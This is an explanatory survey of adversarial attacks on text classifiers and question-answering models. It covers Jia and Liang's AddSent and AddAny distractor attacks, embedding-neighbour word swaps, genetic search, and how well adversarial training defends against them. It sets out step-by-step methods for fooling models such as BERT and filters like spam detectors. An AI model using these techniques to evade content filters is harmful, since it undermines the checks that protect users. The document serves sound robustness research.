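# Input-dependent attacks on language models that read and classify text: distractor sentences, embedding-neighbour word swaps and genetic search

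## What an input-dependent attack is and how it is measured

Many computer systems classify text, for example to filter spam or flag abusive comments. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that such a system makes a mistake, even though the correct answer has not changed. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library for running such attacks, gives a very short example. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. With "spotless" in place of "perfect", it rated the sentence as negative with 100% confidence.

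An input-dependent attack computes a separate alteration for each text, and an alteration that works on one text need not work on any other. A universal attack reuses one alteration on all texts. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) found that placing the words "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of every positive review cut a classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A universal attack needs no new search for each text, but simple heuristics can detect nonsense triggers like this one, according to *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026). An attack fitted to a single text can be designed to produce a sentence that still reads normally.

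Attacks on classifiers also differ from jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get forbidden text out of a generative model. According to Na, Choi and Lee (2025) in *Q-FAKER*, a jailbreak usually adds prompt text around a request, whereas an attack on a classifier edits the words of the input itself. The two lines of research have since moved closer together. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) treats word-swap attacks on classifiers as similar in structure to attacks on search-ranking models and on language models that act as judges.

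### The two kinds of victim model

The victim model is the model under attack. One common kind is the extractive question-answering system, which takes a passage and a question and returns a span, a run of consecutive words from the passage. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected 107,785 questions for *SQuAD*, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, from paid crowdworkers who wrote them about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles. One passage describes precipitation as a product of condensing water vapour "that falls under gravity". The correct span for the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

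Researchers score the answers by F1, which ignores word order and gives partial credit for words shared with a reference answer. Precision P is the share of the system's words that also occur in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's words that the system returned. F1 is 2PR / (P + R). If the reference is "gravity", the answer "under gravity" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2/3. The answer "gravity" scores 1 and "hail" scores 0. Where several people supplied reference answers, the best match counts. The score for a test set is the average over all questions, usually on a scale of 0 to 100. Partly correct answers add to this average, so an F1 of 75 does not necessarily mean that three quarters of the answers were right.

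The other kind of victim is the text classifier, which assigns one label from a fixed list, normally by computing a probability for each label and returning the most probable one. Four datasets recur in this literature. The average text lengths come from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the TextFooler attack.

- IMDB holds whole film reviews of about 215 words, and the model decides whether each is positive or negative.
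- MR (Movie Review) poses the same task on single sentences of about 20 words.
- AG News holds the titles and descriptions of news articles, about 43 words together, which the model sorts into World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology.
- SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference) holds pairs of sentences of about 8 words each, and the model decides whether the first, the premise, entails the second, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open.

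An SNLI example might pair the premise "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" with the hypothesis "A runner wants to head for the finish line", and the correct label is entailment. A hypothesis this short gives an attacker far fewer words to change than a long review does.

### Why no change to a text is invisible

Most early research on adversarial examples dealt with images. An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can change every pixel by a tiny amount. The picture looks the same to a person, but the combined changes make the classifier output a different label.

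*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), which describes a genetic attack, gives two reasons why attacks that slightly change an image's pixels do not carry over to text. First, a reader can notice every change, since even the smallest edit changes a character or word. Second, words are discrete. A pixel can go from 0.50 to 0.51, but nothing lies between "film" and "movie", so the attacker cannot take a small step in whichever direction increases the model's error. One workaround is to represent each word by an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that words used in similar ways lie close together. The attacker could then replace every word with a near neighbour. Alzantot and colleagues reject this too, because changing all the words at once without regard for syntax makes the sentence look odd.

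*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example in text as an altered text that fools the model and also meets a set of constraints. The paper sorts these constraints into four groups and illustrates a violation of each by altering Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

A semantic constraint rules out "a winter's day", which changes the meaning. A grammatical constraint rules out "Shall I compares thee". An overlap constraint limits how many characters may differ, which rules out heavy misspelling. A non-suspicion constraint rules out "Am I gonna compare thee", which keeps the meaning but makes a reader suspect tampering. The constraints that apply depend on the attacker's situation. Someone disguising a plagiarised essay needs correct grammar, whereas people who share an illegal copy of a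 document already know somebody has altered it and do not mind.

Preserving a text's meaning usually preserves the correct answer, but not always. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the sense of a passage but changes its correct label.

### Oversensitivity and overstability

The opposite kind of change, which alters the meaning of a text but not the correct answer, is more useful to an attacker. Jia and Liang (2017) used such changes in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They observed that it is hard to paraphrase reliably by program, since most edits to a sentence change its meaning, so they stopped trying to preserve the passage's meaning and added new material to it.

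Jia and Liang base their reasoning on a distinction between two weaknesses. A model is oversensitive when it reacts to a change that preserves meaning. Examples are an image classifier that gives a picture a new label after imperceptible noise is added, and a sentiment classifier that treats "perfect" and "spotless" as opposites. A model is overstable when its output ignores a change that alters meaning. Jia and Liang illustrate this with the sentences "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". The sentences share most of their words but are about different people and years. An overstable system accepts either as evidence for a question about Tesla.

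A distractor sentence exploits overstability by adding text to a passage that looks relevant to the question but does not answer it. Suppose someone appends "A cold front causes humidity to fall" to the passage on precipitation. The answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is still "gravity", but a system that mostly matches words may return "a cold front", which scores an F1 of 0, because the new sentence also contains "causes" and "to fall". Jia and Liang's main attack, AddSent, generates such sentences automatically.

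Word-swap attacks exploit a model's oversensitivity. The attacker replaces words with supposed synonyms, and the model changes its answer when it should not. This demonstrates oversensitivity only if the swap preserved the meaning. If an attack replaces "funny" with "strange" in a film review and the classifier moves from positive to negative, the new label may be correct. With distractors, the risk is that the added sentence contradicts the original answer or supplies a second valid one. The reliability of a reported success therefore depends, in both families, on how well the evaluation checked that the correct answer stayed the same.

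### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris et al.) breaks every attack into a goal, a set of allowed changes (called a transformation), constraints and a search method, and rebuilds 16 published attacks from these components.

If the goal is untargeted, an attack on a classifier succeeds when the model outputs any wrong label; if it is targeted, the model must output one particular wrong label. With only two labels, as in IMDB, these goals are the same. The attack applies the allowed changes to generate candidate texts, for instance by adding a sentence to the end or by swapping a word for an embedding neighbour, which is a word within a set distance of it in the embedding space. It then uses the constraints to discard candidates that differ too much from the original.

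Let F be the victim model, x the original text and y its correct label. The attacker looks for a text x′ that the allowed changes can produce, such that F(x′) ≠ y and every constraint C₁(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′) holds. A typical constraint is Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε, where Sim measures similarity and ε is the lowest similarity the attacker accepts. Jin and colleagues compute Sim by turning each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) with the Universal Sentence Encoder and taking the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

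The search method decides which of the allowed alterations to try, and in what order. It has to be selective because the number of possible texts grows quickly with the number of replaceable words. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) defines the search space as all altered texts that the permitted changes can produce and that satisfy the constraints. If a review has ten replaceable words with eight candidate replacements each, every position has nine options, counting the original word. That gives 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, versions before the constraints remove any.

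Separating the parts of an attack also makes attacks easier to compare. The genetic attack and TextFooler both take replacements from a counter-fitted embedding, a word embedding adjusted to move synonyms together and antonyms apart. The genetic attack searches by breeding a population of altered texts, while TextFooler changes the most influential words first. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had reported for the genetic attack, but TextFooler also applied looser constraints. Morris and colleagues objected in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that nobody could tell from the published rates alone whether TextFooler had the better search method.

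### What the attacker can see of the model

Attacks also differ in how much information they need about the victim model. *Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four levels, which the table lists from least to most access.

| Access | What the attacker sees | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing of the victim model | Blind, hard black-box |
| Label-only | The final answer for each submitted text | Decision-based, hard-label |
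| Score | The probability or confidence for each answer | Score-based |
| Gradient | The parameters, and from them how the output responds to small changes of input | White-box |

The meaning of "black-box" varies between papers. Zang and colleagues use it for any attack without gradient access, whereas Na and colleagues use it only for attacks with label-only or score access and call attacks with no access "hard black-box".

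With no access, the attacker can rely on a general guess about how such models fail, or craft the text against their own model and hope for transfer, meaning that a text altered to fool one model also fools another. Label-only access lets the attacker test candidates but gives little guidance, because a text that almost fools the model gets the same label as one that comes nowhere close. Score access reveals partial progress. If a classifier rates a review as 99% positive, and as 93% positive after one word swap, the attacker knows that the swap helped and can build on it, even though the label is unchanged. The genetic attack and TextFooler both depend on these scores, while AddSent needs only the victim's final answers to a few candidate passages.

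An attacker with access to the model's gradients can avoid most of the trial and error of submitting every candidate replacement. One backward pass through the network is enough to estimate how much each replacement would raise the model's error. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) note in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* that this estimate assumes that the error changes almost linearly around the original text and that only one word changes. They add that both assumptions probably fail in most cases, but the search usually finds an adversarial example anyway.

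Researchers disagree about which level is realistic. Zang and colleagues favour the two middle levels, because outsiders rarely have the parameters and blind attacks perform poorly. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) calls label-only access the most realistic. Na and colleagues argue that even label-only access assumes too much, because most models run inside a larger system whose users never see the model's output. The realistic level depends largely on the product. Microsoft's commercial sentiment service returned scores to its customers, so Zang and colleagues could attack it with score access, but a spammer learns at most whether a message got through.

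### How researchers count success

Suppose a victim model classifies 900 of 1,000 test texts correctly. The attacker works only on those 900, because the model already gets the other 100 wrong. The attack finds an alteration that changes the model's answer for 810 of the 900.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts, originally classified correctly, for which the attack finds such an alteration. Here it is 810/900, or 90%. After-attack accuracy is the model's accuracy on the test set once every successful alteration has taken effect. The model still classifies 90 of the 1,000 texts correctly, so its after-attack accuracy is 9%. The two measures are linked:

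after-attack accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

In the example, the after-attack accuracy is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09, or 9%. A weaker model that started at 80% would end at 8% under an equally successful attack, so a low after-attack accuracy should always be reported with the original accuracy. Alzantot and colleagues attacked only correctly classified texts to keep the victim model's own errors out of their results. The usual practice of drawing around 1,000 such texts, rather than using all of them, may introduce selection bias, according to *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021).

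A success rate of 90% means that the attack found at least one altered version that fooled the model for 90% of the reviews it attacked. The attack may try hundreds of versions of a review, and only one has to work for the review to count as a success. The rate therefore doesn't measure what share of the altered versions fool the model, or how likely a random synonym swap is to cause an error.

For question answering, Jia and Liang instead report the average F1 on the altered passages and compare it with the average on the originals. Because F1 gives partial credit, a fall in F1 cannot be converted directly into a success rate.

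The perturbed-word rate is the percentage of words in the text that the attack changed. Replacing three words changes 15% of a 20-word MR sentence but only 1.4% of a 215-word IMDB review. Many attacks cap this rate. Alzantot and colleagues set the cap at 20% for film reviews and 25% for SNLI hypotheses, so an attack could change at most two words in a nine-word hypothesis. They counted any attack that exceeded the cap as a failure, and noted that a higher cap would raise the success rate but lower the quality of the texts.

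The other figure is the query count, the number of texts submitted to the victim model during the search. Zang and colleagues report that an earlier attack by some of the same researchers needed more than 2,000 queries on average for a single adversarial example, which they consider impractical outside the laboratory. Queries take time, and a commercial service may charge for them. The service's operator may also detect the attack by noticing a long run of near-identical texts from one user.

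## Sentences that resemble the question (AddSent)

AddSent, Jia and Liang's main attack, turns the question into a distractor sentence. It keeps most of the question's words, changes a few so that the sentence is about something else, and includes a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one. It then adds this sentence to the end of the passage and changes nothing else.

One AddSent example uses a passage on Super Bowl 50, which mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" The system tested was an ensemble (several trained copies that vote) of BiDAF, a neural question-answering system from 2016. It correctly answered "John Elway". After the attack added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the passage, the ensemble changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

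### The four steps

Jia and Liang explain the procedure with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. **Alter the question.** A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of relations between English words. It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word of the same part of speech in GloVe, a widely used word embedding. Here "domestic" becomes "foreign" and "ABC" becomes "NBC", which gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If the program finds nothing to change, it gives up and leaves the passage as it was.
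2. **Choose a fake answer.** The program assigns the correct answer to one of 26 types, such as person or abbreviation. Jia and Liang picked one fake answer for each type by hand. In this case the correct answer is a proper noun that the software did not recognise as a named entity, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. **Turn both into a statement.** About 50 handwritten rules convert questions into statements according to their grammatical structure. One rule turns "What [noun phrase] [verb phrase]?" into "The [noun phrase] of [answer] [verb phrase]". The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
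4. **Repair and filter.** The rules and the grammar software make mistakes, so five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, each correct the sentence independently. Three other workers then throw out any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer. Between zero and five versions remain.

The first step keeps the original answer correct. If the program skipped it and wrote "The ABC division of Central Park handles domestic television distribution", the passage would support two answers, and a system that returned "Central Park" would not clearly be wrong. With "NBC" and "foreign" in place of "ABC" and "domestic", the sentence is about a different company and market, so it can be true alongside the original passage.

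GloVe neighbours often change the meaning in this way, because words that occur in similar contexts can be the names of rivals, such as two television networks. The method fails when the neighbour means the same thing. Jia and Liang read 100 randomly chosen cases in which AddSent had fooled the BiDAF ensemble. In one, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", so the new sentence did contradict the correct answer. They also found seven minor grammar mistakes, including "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters." Of the 100 sentences, 75 contained a changed name, 33 an antonym and 17 a changed number or date, with some overlap.

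AddSent puts the distractor sentence at the end of the passage partly for convenience. A sentence in the middle could separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to, and readers expect the first sentence to introduce the topic.

### Choosing among the approved sentences

AddSent tries every approved sentence on the victim model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. This requires at most five queries and label-only access. A variant, AddOneSent, picks one approved sentence at random without querying the model, so it needs no access. Jia and Liang also built AddAny, which searches for ungrammatical word sequences and needs score access.

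Both AddSent and AddOneSent leave a passage unaltered if the workers filter out every candidate sentence. The dataset site Hugging Face lists 3,560 question-passage pairs in the released AddSent file and 1,787 in the AddOneSent file. AddOneSent adds one sentence per question and the experiment used 1,000 questions, so the second file presumably contains the 1,000 originals and 787 altered passages. If so, about a fifth of the questions had no distractor, and the average scores understate the effect on the rest.

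### Results on sixteen systems

Jia and Liang drew 1,000 questions at random from SQuAD's development set, since the official test set is not public. They designed the attack using four systems, the single and ensemble versions of the neural readers BiDAF and Match-LSTM. They then ran it on twelve other published systems to check that its success was not specific to the first four.

AddSent reduced the average F1 of the sixteen systems from 75.4 to 36.4, and every system lost nearly half of its score or more. The table gives a selection. The mean for AddOneSent is calculated from the sixteen published scores.

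| System | Original F1 | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81.1 | 39.4 | 49.8 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 46.9 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 46.6 | 56.0 |
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 27.3 | 39.0 |
| Logistic regression baseline | 50.4 | 23.2 | 30.4 |
| Mean of all sixteen | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |

About three quarters of the average loss remains under AddOneSent, so most of the damage does not depend on tailoring the sentence to the model being attacked. ReasoNet's ensemble had the highest score on the original questions, but both versions of Mnemonic Reader did better under attack. Jia and Liang suspect that this is because Mnemonic Reader has a component that relates distant parts of a passage, which may help it collect all the evidence for the correct answer.

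The errors suggest that the content of the added sentence misleads the systems, rather than the extra length of the passage. Jia and Liang looked at questions that their four main systems had answered exactly right before the attack and wrongly after it. In 96.6% of these failures, the system took its answer from the added sentence. Occasionally it returned a very long span. BiDAF predicts the start and the end of an answer separately, so it can place the end in the distractor while the start stays in the original text. In 5.0% of its failures, the single BiDAF model returned more than 29 words, the length of the longest correct answer in the development set.

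### Human readers

To check that people could still find the correct answer, Jia and Liang had three crowdworkers answer each question by copying text from the passage, then took the majority response. Human F1 was 92.6 on the original passages, 79.5 on AddSent and 89.2 on AddOneSent.

Much of the 13.1-point drop in human scores on AddSent comes from the scoring. AddSent counts only the worst result from up to five versions of a passage, and a different group of people may make a mistake on each version. If each group had an independent 5% chance of a careless error on a question, the chance that at least one of five groups would err would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The score would also fall if five groups read the same unaltered passage and only the worst result counted. A trained model doesn't make random errors of this kind, because it normally gives the same answer each time it receives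 the same text.

AddOneSent avoids this problem by using one version per question. On that test, people lost 3.4 points, while the sixteen systems lost about 29 on average. People also made a different kind of error, since only 27.3% of their wrong answers after the attack came from the distractor sentence.

The workers' scores show that the distractors rarely mislead readers. They don't show whether readers notice the distractors, because the workers were asked only to answer the question, not to judge whether somebody had tampered with the passage. A reader could find a sentence about the NBC division of Central Park odd and still give the same answer.

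### Which questions resisted the attack

Systems were more likely to withstand AddSent when the question shared an exact phrase with the original passage. Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the passage, compared with 21.0% of those on which it failed. In such cases, a system that looks for matching words presumably scores the sentence containing the answer at least as highly as the distractor.

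Short questions also offered some protection. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the BiDAF ensemble's successes and only 11.8% of its failures. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question. A distractor built from a long question still shares most of its words, but in a short question the changed word may be most of the content, so the distractor no longer looks relevant. The model still failed on some short questions. For "How does Kenya curb corruption?", a worker had reduced the distractor to "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption".

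Both patterns suggest that these systems rely heavily on word overlap. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, trace this reliance to SQuAD. Most SQuAD questions are answered by a sentence worded much like the question, so a model is rarely penalised during training for choosing the most similar sentence.

### Pretrained models

The sixteen systems date from before BERT and similar models, which learn from large amounts of general text before they are trained to answer questions. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, tested the large versions of three such models on the AddSent passages. They measured exact match, the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, which is stricter than F1.

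| Model | Original exact match | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 85.8 | 61.5 | 70.3 |
| XLNet | 85.2 | 61.6 | 67.7 |
| BERT | 82.5 | 55.9 | 64.6 |
| Match-LSTM (for comparison) | 60.8 | 24.8 | 30.0 |

The pretrained models lost between 28% and 32% of their original score on AddSent, while Match-LSTM lost 59%. Aspillaga and colleagues concluded that models that do better on ordinary questions tend to be more robust, and that models' reading ability is improving along with their scores. The loss is still large, particularly for smaller models. In *QAInfomax* (2019), the smaller base version of BERT had an F1 of 51.0 on AddSent and 63.4 on AddOneSent. Irrelevant text also affects large language models. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) found that a strongly distracting passage beside the correct one lowered their accuracy by 6 to 11 points.

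### Training on distractor sentences

Jia and Liang tested whether including distractors in the training data would defend the single version of BiDAF. Paying crowdworkers to correct a sentence for every training question would have cost too much, so they ran only the first three steps and used the uncorrected sentences. They trained one model from scratch on the original and altered passages, and another on the originals alone.

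Training on passages with distractors raised F1 on AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4 and barely changed F1 on ordinary passages, which went from 75.8 to 75.1. Most of the gain disappeared when Jia and Liang tested both models on AddSentMod, a version of the attack with two superficial changes. It puts the distractor at the beginning of the passage and uses different fake answers, so that "Charles Babbage" replaces "Jeff Dean" as the fake person. The retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 for the model trained without distractors.

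Jia and Liang infer that the retrained model had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the familiar fake answers. Both rules work well during training because AddSent always puts its sentence in the same place and takes its fake answers from a short list of names. Neither rule requires the model to distinguish a sentence about NBC from one that answers a question about ABC.

Other forms of retraining have also had mixed results. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned trained models on a small amount of data from difficult test sets to find out whether a failure reflects a limit of the model or a gap in its training data. On the adversarial SQuAD questions, scores improved but accuracy on the original data fell, according to the summary in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*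 (2019) perturbed a model's inputs numerically, along its gradients, instead of adding sentences. The resulting BERT model had the best AddSent score in that comparison, but largely because it was also better at ordinary questions.

### AddSentDiverse

Wang and Bansal designed AddSentDiverse to remove the two shortcuts. It inserts each distractor at a random position in the passage. It also draws each fake answer at random from all answers of the same type in the SQuAD training data, instead of from a fixed list, so that a model can't learn to recognize distractors by particular names.

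They tested a stronger version of BiDAF, the third-best single model on the public SQuAD ranking in January 2018. Altered passages made up 20% of its training data. The table shows its F1 after three kinds of training, with a column for each distractor position in the test passages. AddSentMod again combines the front position with new fake answers.

| Training data | No distractor | End (AddSent) | Front | Random | AddSentMod |
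|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

The second row shows Jia and Liang's result repeated on another model. Training on AddSent helps a great deal when the distractor comes last, but adds only about five points on AddSentMod. After training on AddSentDiverse, the model scores about the same on all four attacks and loses roughly one point on ordinary questions.

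Separate experiments showed that the distractor's position mattered more than the choice of fake answers. A model trained with the distractor always first scored 79.81 when the test distractor also came first, but 60.22 when it came last. A model trained with it always last scored 79.54 when the test distractor came last and 51.96 when it came first. A model trained with random positions but the old fixed list of fake answers still scored 73.65 on AddSentMod, only 3.4 points below the full method.

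Ordinary word embeddings often place antonyms close together, because opposites appear in similar contexts. Wang and Bansal therefore also gave the model two signals for each word, indicating whether WordNet lists a synonym or an antonym of it in the other text (the passage for a question word, and the question for a passage word). With AddSentDiverse training, this raised F1 to 78.91 on AddSent and recovered most of the loss on ordinary questions. Without such training the signals hardly helped (44.60 on AddSent), presumably because they are of little use on ordinary SQuAD passages. Of the remaining AddSent errors, 63.7% were on questions that the model already got wrong without a distractor, and 33.3% came from the added sentence.

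All four attacks in this evaluation use the same rules to generate distractor sentences. The results show that the model no longer depends on the distractor's position or on particular names, but the evaluation does not include distractors written in other ways.

A more recent result looks even better but is harder to interpret. In a student project, *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) trained the pretrained model ELECTRA-base on a mixture of 80% SQuAD and 20% AddSent data. Exact match on AddSent rose from 68.9 to 88.4, with no loss on SQuAD. However, the 1,779 AddSent examples they started from are half of the released file, which contains several versions of many questions, so the training and test data may well overlap. They also ran no test like AddSentMod, which exposed the weakness of Jia and Liang's retrained model.

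### Distractors and paraphrases

Training against distractors can reduce a model's overstability but make it more oversensitive, so it handles harmless rewording less well. Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, tested for both weaknesses. Their first test set mixed AddSent passages with questions from SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset in which some questions have no answer in the passage. For the second, they replaced words in the question or the relevant sentence with synonyms.

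BERT-base trained on ordinary SQuAD examples had an F1 of 73.1 on the synonym set, but only 26.4 after training on the distractor set alone. Mnemonic Reader's F1 fell less, from 67.0 to 52.0. Part of BERT's drop may come from the SQuAD 2.0 questions, which teach a model to decline to answer. Zhou and colleagues noticed that most models had learned to choose "unanswerable" as a strategy. Training on ordinary, distractor and synonym examples together avoided the drop. BERT then scored 84.1 on the distractor set and 76.5 on the synonym set, although its F1 on unaltered questions fell from 82.7 to 79.0.

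### Multiple-choice questions

AddSent needs a fake answer because answers in SQuAD are spans of text, and the dataset supplies no wrong ones. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2020) adapted the attack to RACE, a dataset of reading comprehension questions from examinations, where each question's four options already include wrong answers.

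Their program replaces nouns and numbers in the question with GloVe neighbours, and one adjective, adverb or verb with its antonym. It changes only one word to an antonym because two can cancel out. For example, "likely to obey" and "unlikely to disobey" mean the same thing. For the 28.9% of questions in which it finds nothing to replace, it inserts "not". It then attaches one of the wrong options to the altered question and places the result at a random point in the passage. It does this twice, with different replacement words and a different wrong option each time. The program never queries the victim model.

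In one example, the question to complete is "Everett was trying to persuade Mr. Hanson to", and the correct option is "provide money for a skateboard park". One of the added sentences is "Zimmerman was trying to dissuade Mr. Morrison to build an art centre for children." The people are different and the verb means the opposite, but the sentence ends with one of the wrong options word for word.

Si and colleagues applied this to all 4,934 questions in their test set.

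| Model | Original accuracy | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 86.0% | 69.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 83.7% | 62.3% |
| XLNet | 79.9% | 54.1% |
| BERT-large | 68.5% | 25.5% |

BERT's accuracy fell almost to the 25% that random guessing would achieve. The better models lost proportionally less, as Aspillaga and colleagues also found on SQuAD. Paid annotators who checked 50 of the altered questions judged 98% of them comprehensible and answerable, and answered 89.8% correctly, compared with all 50 in a sample of the originals. Si and colleagues examined the wrong answers and attributed them to ordinary misreadings, not to the added sentences.

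They also repeated the retraining experiment. After RoBERTa had trained on distractors for a quarter of the training questions, its accuracy under attack rose from 62.3% to 88.0%, higher than its 82.1% accuracy on unaltered questions. The model may have learned to use the added sentences as clues, because an option that appears in one is always wrong and can be eliminated.

To check this, Si and colleagues joined the unaltered question to the correct option and inserted the result into the passage, which gave away the answer. The original RoBERTa model scored 95.8% on this test. The retrained model scored 19.7%, worse than guessing, because it had learned to reject whichever option the inserted text contained.

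## Word sequences found by search (AddAny)

AddSent tries at most five versions of one sentence, all built from the question by the same rules. Jia and Liang's other attack, AddAny, instead adds ten words to the end of the passage, ignoring grammar, and picks each word by its effect on the victim model's scores. In a talk on the paper, Jia and Liang argued that incoherent text cannot provide evidence for a wrong answer, so the correct answer should stay the same whichever words the search picks.

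### The search

AddAny uses local search, which means that it improves a sequence by changing one word at a time.

1. **Start at random.** The program draws ten words from the 1,000 most frequent words in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English.
2. **Collect candidates for one position.** It goes through the ten positions in random order. For each, it draws 20 new common words and adds all the words of the question.
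3. **Test every candidate.** It puts each candidate into the position, leaves the other nine words alone and submits the passage to the model. It keeps the candidate that gives the lowest expected F1, a measure explained below.
4. **Stop or go on.** The search ends as soon as the model's best answer has an F1 of 0. Otherwise it continues for up to six passes over the ten positions. If three passes have not been enough, the program starts four more random sequences and works on all five in parallel.

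The talk shows this with a passage about Nikola Tesla, who left Gospić for Prague in January 1880. The question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", and the BiDAF ensemble correctly answers "Prague". The search starts from "heavy industry art countries applied design theory even medical process". One step replaces "theory" with "city", and a later one replaces "applied" with "what". The final sequence is "what 30 city 1880 what move city city medical move", and the model answers "medical". Eight of the ten words come from the question, and only "medical" is left from the starting sequence.

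### Why the search needs scores

A question-answering system such as BiDAF computes a probability for every span it could return. Expected F1 is the average F1 of these spans, weighted by their probabilities:

expected F1 = Σₐ P(a) × F1(a, correct answer)

The sum runs over all possible answers a. Suppose the model gives "Prague" a probability of 0.80, "for Prague" 0.15 and "Gospić" 0.05. Their F1 scores are 1, 2/3 and 0, so the expected F1 is 0.80 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.90. Changing one word in the added sequence shifts the probabilities to 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25, which lowers the expected F1 to 0.70. The model still answers "Prague", which has an F1 of 1.

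An attacker with label-only access would see no difference between these two sequences. Jia and Liang call the F1 of the single best answer piecewise constant, meaning that it stays the same through most word changes and then jumps when a different span becomes the best answer. Expected F1 usually differs at least slightly between candidates, so the search can rank them.

AddAny needs score access but not gradients. It uses the probabilities of all the answers, not only the confidence in the best one. Jia and Liang ran AddAny only on their four main systems because some of the twelve systems on which they checked AddSent did not output these probabilities.

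### The cost in queries

The paper's settings imply roughly 5,400 queries for a question of ten different words. Each position has about 30 candidates, 20 common words and 10 from the question. Ten positions therefore take about 300 queries per pass, or 1,800 over six passes for a single sequence. But the search adds four more sequences for the last three passes, so the first three take 900 queries and the last three take 5 × 900 = 4,500.

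The figure of 5,400 queries is an upper limit, since the search stops at the first success. It is consistent with Jia and Liang's remark that AddAny can need thousands of queries per example, which was one reason they tested only 1,000 questions. Even 5,400 queries cover only a tiny part of the search space, because the 1,000 common words alone can form 10³⁰ ten-word sequences.

### Results

AddAny lowered the average F1 of the four systems from 75.7 to 6.7. The AddCommon variant draws its candidates only from the common words, without adding words from the question.

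| System | Original F1 | AddSent | AddAny | AddCommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 27.3 | 7.6 | 38.9 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 29.4 | 11.7 | 51.0 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 34.3 | 4.8 | 41.7 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 2.7 | 52.6 |
| Mean | 75.7 | 31.3 | 6.7 | 46.1 |

The BiDAF ensemble had the best score on the original passages and the worst under AddAny, so accuracy on ordinary questions gave no protection against the attack. Pretraining did not help either. *Leveraging Extracted Model Adversaries for Improved Black Box Attacks* (Nizar and Kobren, 2020) repeated the attack on BERT-base, and its F1 fell from 89.9 to 5.9. Grammatical distractors do less damage to pretrained models than AddAny does. *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems* (Jia, 2020) reports that they reduced a then state-of-the-art model's score from 92 to 61.

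The gap between AddAny and AddCommon shows how much the attack gains from using the question's words. Without them, AddCommon still lowers the four systems' scores by almost 30 points on average. AddOneSent does slightly more damage without querying the systems, leaving a mean score of 43.4 (calculated from the published scores). Against AddCommon, both ensembles scored 11 or 12 points higher than their single-model counterparts.

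Several of the wrong answers under AddCommon look roughly like the kind of phrase the question asks for. On the Tesla question, the added words "finally back would move york hotel through then immediately later" led the BiDAF ensemble to answer "york hotel". For "Where did he claim the blueprint was stored?", it answered "near policy", the last two words of the added sequence.

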